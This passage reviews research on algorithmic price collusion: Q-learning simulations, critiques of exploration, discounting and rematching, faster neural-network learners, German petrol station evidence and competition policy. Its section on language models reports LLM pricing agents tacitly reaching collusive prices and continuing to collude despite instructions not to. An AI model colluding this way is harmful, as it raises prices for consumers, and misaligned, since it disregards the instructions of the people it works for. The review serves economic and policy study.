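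Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to insufficient exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza studied two programs without memory that chose between cooperating and undercutting, and found that the programs' estimation errors can become correlated. Each program updates its estimate for undercutting faster than its estimate for cooperating, and both can end up switching between the two options, which keeps average profit above the competitive level. More random exploration removed the effect. Waltman and Kaymak explained their own results in a similar way, saying that their programs experimented less while output was low.

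Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that prices can stay high after exploration ends. Their programs start with every entry at zero and choose better-rated prices more often. All the firms may then happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, so the programs never try undercutting and never learn that it is profitable. The same can happen at the competitive price, so chance decides which price the firms end up charging. The proof doesn't show that this outcome is common, and it can't fully explain the 2020 simulations. Random exploration there updated every entry about 20 times, so the programs did try undercutting, although mostly while their rivals were still setting prices largely at random.

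In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs have simply failed to learn that they could earn more by undercutting. They argue that which one occurs often depends on how the programs explore. To show this, they simulated a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. One group of programs explored at random. The other started with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high, and tried other prices as each one earned less than estimated.

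Without memory, the programs that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest listed price above cost, about 1.07. Those that started with high estimates settled well above it, although they could not punish a rival for cutting its price. With a one-period memory, random exploration led to competitive prices when the discount factor δ was low and to more than 80% of monopoly profit when it was high. The programs that started with high estimates charged high prices even when δ was close to zero. Forced price cuts showed that punishment sustained the high prices reached through random exploration. It did not sustain the high prices of the programs that started with high estimates when they had no memory or when δ was close to zero.

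This is a good answer to the claim that Q-learning produces high prices regardless of incentives. It also casts doubt on the 98% profit gain in the 2020 article, which came from programs that explored in the same way as the second group. Exploration in the runs with memory is also open to question. The reply gives only one exploration setting, β = 0.0004, which allows each program about 2,500 random choices. If that setting also applied to these runs, each program made fewer than one random choice, on average, for each of the 3,375 entries.

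The reply classifies high prices as genuine or spurious collusion by whether a forced one-period price cut is punished. The 2026 study found pairs of algorithms that punish such a cut but don't use a much better plan available to them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore consider the baseline result genuine when judged against a single price cut but spurious when judged against the best plan.

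## Learning time, unfamiliar rivals and competition policy

The programs take a very long time to reach high prices. Calvano and colleagues plot average profit in the representative experiment over 1.5 million periods, which is about 14 years if firms set a new price every five minutes, or 17 days if they set one every second. The authors call the time scale an open issue but give several reasons why it may matter less than it seems.

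Profits started to rise well before the programs settled. The early random prices were high on average, so to remove their effect the authors calculated what the firms would earn if they charged the competitive price whenever they were not exploring. Actual profits soon exceeded this benchmark, modestly at first and then by more.

A firm could also train its program in a simulated market before using it in a real one, as the Go program AlphaGo trained against itself for weeks before facing professionals. One session takes only a few seconds of computing time. In financial markets, millions of periods can pass within days or even hours, although Calvano and his co-authors concede that their model of demand does not fit such markets and that traders usually have less power over prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since simulated trading programs and found that the programs can develop cartel-like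 behaviour without communicating, according to The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits*. Calvano and his co-authors also expect newer learning methods to need fewer periods than Q-learning.

### Profits that come too late to count

Den Boer and colleagues object that, at the paper's discount factor of δ = 0.95, the high profits come too late to matter to the firm. Profit 165 periods ahead has a weight of 0.95¹⁶⁵, or about 0.0002. Even if a firm earned the lowest possible profit until then and the highest possible profit afterwards, the later periods would make up less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit.

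In those 165 periods, the programs barely begin to use what they learn. In the representative experiment, a program has about a 95% chance of choosing all 165 prices at random. For a firm that starts from scratch, the discounted benefit of using the program therefore depends almost entirely on whether random prices from the list are profitable.

One response is that a discount factor of 0.95 is far too low for short periods. If a firm sets a new price every five minutes, that factor means it values profit a little over an hour from now half as much as profit now. Den Boer and colleagues consider 0.9999 reasonable for a firm that changes prices daily and faces interest of 3.7% a year.

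Raising the discount factor δ gives later profits more weight but also makes learning harder. A constant profit has a discounted value of 1/(1 − δ) times its amount per period, so the entries in the Q-table have to reach much larger values. Two firms that price at random earn 0.280 each per period, and two that both charge 1.78 earn 0.323 each. The discounted value of that difference is about 0.9 at δ = 0.95 and about 430 at δ = 0.9999, yet each period still adds less than 0.43 of new profit to the estimates. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that exploration fades before the entries can reach those values.

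In Calvano et al.'s simulations of the baseline market, the profit gain fell as δ approached 1 but stayed above 70%. In their market with only two prices, the share of pairs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell to zero. Longer exploration did not prevent this and made the sessions even longer. Calvano et al. accept that some combination of δ and β might eventually benefit a firm, but argue that if someone has to search for it, the programs are no longer learning to collude on their own.

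The objection assumes that the firm and its program use the same discount factor. A patient firm could run a program with δ = 0.95 and still care about the profit it earns years later. Discounting would not rule out a benefit for such a firm, but the firm would have to wait for it. If each period lasted five minutes, the program would still be choosing two-thirds of its prices at random after almost a year.

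A firm would also want to know whether another pricing method earns more. Den Boer and colleagues tried Exp3, a standard rule that ignores rivals' past prices. It favours the prices that have earned the most so far and gives extra weight to results from prices it rarely tries. The table shows discounted profit, on the same scale as the profit gain, over the periods that matter at each discount factor.

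| δ | Q-learning against Q-learning | Exp3 against Q-learning | Q-learning against Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

At 0.95 the choice of method hardly matters, because neither has enough time to learn. At 0.9999, a firm with a Q-learning rival earns clearly more by using Exp3, and the rival loses almost half of its gain. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that a rational firm would have little reason to choose Q-learning. Even at 0.9999, the comparison covers only the first 84,516 periods, and the Q-learning program chooses more than 70% of its prices at random throughout. The comparison therefore tested Exp3 against a program that was still exploring, and Exp3 might do worse against one that had finished.

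In the published version of their study, den Boer and colleagues add that the two programs start at the same moment with the same settings and price list. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement. Unequal learning parameters made little difference in the 2020 simulations, so the objection is stronger when applied to the common starting time and price list. The starting values in the table raise a similar problem, because a firm can calculate them only if it already knows how customers respond to every combination of prices.

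### Programs that meet a new rival

Training in advance helps only if a program can use what it learned against a rival it has never met. To test this, Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different finished sessions and let them play on. The programs kept updating their tables but no longer explored. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. When the researchers switched exploration back on, the gain returned to its original level.

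Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the rematching with learning switched off. In 2,000 random pairings, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Programs that had charged the same price with their old partners did no better with each other, so being used to different prices does not fully explain the drop. If both firms charge the same price, 13% corresponds to a profit gain of about 22%, close to the 20% in the original experiment when trained programs first met.

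A firm that trains its program and then stops it from learning should expect prices not far above the competitive level. If the program keeps learning, high prices may return, but the firm loses real profits while the program relearns. Relearning took tens of thousands of periods in the original experiment, or several months at five minutes a period.

It is uncertain how much the earlier training contributed to the quick recovery, because the rematched programs also did not explore. The original sessions could not settle until exploration had almost stopped, which by itself took hundreds of thousands of periods. A comparison with untrained programs that also did not explore would have separated the effect of training from the effect of not exploring.

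Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found the same collapse with a list of 20 prices. When they matched programs with rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners, the profit gain fell by 72% on average. Continued learning restored fairly high profits, but they judged that this would take too long in a real market.

In some of the markets Eschenbaum and colleagues studied, collusion seemed to survive a change of rival if each program set its price based only on its own last price. But such a program cannot punish a rival's price cut, so this is not collusion in the sense of the 2020 paper. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that authorities should worry more about firms coordinating the design of their programs beforehand than about what the programs learn in the market.

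Den Boer and colleagues raise a more basic problem with training in advance. The rules of Go are known, so a program can practise the real game on its own. But a firm does not know exactly how its customers respond to prices, and can find out only by selling to them or doing market research.

### Faster learners

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested whether a more modern method learns faster in the same two-firm market. The method, soft actor-critic, uses one neural network to estimate how profitable each price is and another to choose prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the program can explore more where it is less certain. The program maximises average profit, so it needs no discount factor.

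These programs could reach high prices with working punishments in about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. But 50,000 periods is still almost six years if prices change every hour, or about six months if they change every five minutes.

The results were also weaker. Across 100 sessions the average profit gain was about 30%, and Frick estimates that random pricing would give 40%. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. This share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. An unprofitable cut is therefore evidence of collusion only if prices are also high. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

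In the sessions that passed the test, the rival punished a price cut for one period and prices then rose gradually, as they had with Q-learning. Frick also tried another neural-network method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods. It charged high prices regardless of what the rival did, so a rival could easily exploit it. In Frick's simulations, algorithms could therefore learn quickly to charge high prices, but they only sometimes learned to punish price cuts effectively as well.

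#### Language models

Language models need far less time, probably because they have already learned a good deal about pricing from their training text. Fish and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market and told it to maximise long-run profit. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, although small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose.

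*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended this to four firms and to models from four companies. Each run lasted 200 periods, or 17 hours at five minutes a period. Lee used each company's cheapest model and kept its reasoning to a minimum. Every period, Lee gave the model the last 20 periods' prices and its own short notes, but never an explanation of how demand worked.

When all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 79% with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. GPT produced no gain, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not lower the profit gain on average, although the gain was lower when every firm used a different model. This is some evidence against the idea that programs can coordinate only with copies of themselves.

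It is less clear whether punishment kept these prices high. In the mixed markets, Gemini charged the highest prices, but when a rival undercut it after prices had settled, it lowered its own price only about one time in five. Its rivals charged slightly less, and those using Claude or DeepSeek earned more.

The objection about learning time is weak when applied to language models, but these models differ from the programs in the 2020 paper, which learned only from their own profits. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which instructing language models not to collude did not reduce collusion between them, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

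### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who studied petrol stations in Germany, where many appear to have adopted pricing software in 2017. Calvano and colleagues describe the method in a July 2020 policy article. Stations do not disclose what software they use, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to nearby rivals. They then compared local markets where stations had adopted the software with those where they had not.

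A station may adopt software because local conditions have changed, and those conditions could also affect its prices. The researchers therefore used nationwide adoption by the station's brand to predict the station's own adoption.

Prices did not change significantly when only one station in a local market adopted the software, but they rose when a nearby competitor adopted it too. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, report the published estimate that margins increased by 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. There was no change at stations without local competitors. This pattern is hard to explain if the software just helped each station judge its customers better, because a station with no competitors should then have benefited as well.

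The researchers could see prices but not the software's strategies, so they could not tell whether it punished price cuts or even learned by trial and error. Competing stations may also have bought the software from the same supplier. The timing does not fit the 2020 simulations either. Margins rose over a couple of years, while prices changed about once an hour, as Frick points out. At that rate, a million periods would take more than a century. If the stations' programs did learn to collude, they learned much faster than Q-learning or had extensive training beforehand.

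### What competition authorities can do

Calvano and colleagues write that their findings "should probably ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. Authorities have been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because they regard it as very difficult for people to achieve. If it is easier for programs, authorities that remain as lenient will leave more harmful cases unchallenged.

Calvano et al. also point out that an authority can demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of the industry, which it cannot do with a human manager. They suggest this could reduce the risk of punishing innocent firms and so allow stricter enforcement.

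The rematching results make such tests harder. A program that keeps prices high with its usual rival may price almost competitively against a substitute, so an authority would need both firms' programs, including everything they had learned in the market. It would also have to decide what to test, because a program can make a single price cut unprofitable for its rival and still leave the rival another strategy that is much more profitable.

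In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (*Science*, 2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues propose a policy change to close the legal gap that Harrington had described. They call on computer scientists, economists and legal scholars to work out how to implement it.

Bichler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tacit collusion was legal in most jurisdictions. By then, competition authorities in several countries, including France, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Norway and Sweden, had published policy papers on algorithms.

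Existing law deals better with cases in which people have made an agreement. Bichler and colleagues mention a British investigation into sellers of posters on Amazon, who used simple pricing software to carry out a cartel. A July 2020 article by Calvano and colleagues discusses two further cases. Competitors may hand their pricing to the same software company, which then coordinates them, or programmers may build cooperation into the software. Calvano and colleagues argue that none of these cases raises a new legal problem, because responsibility still lies with people who made or arranged the agreement. In the 2020 simulations, the firms have no common supplier and nobody tells the programs to cooperate. Language models may blur the distinction, since competing firms could rent the same model without agreeing on anything.

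Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to run a cartel or program them to collude. They don't rule out autonomous collusion, but in their view a program would pose a real threat only if it could handle random demand that was unknown in advance, raise the profits the firm cares about, work without starting at the same time as its rival, and do well against other kinds of program.

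They expect such a program to have one part that colludes, one that competes and one that chooses between them to suit the current rival. They advise authorities to learn to recognise this structure in a firm's code. That would help little with a language model, whose code has no separate part for collusion, so an authority would have to test how the model behaves.
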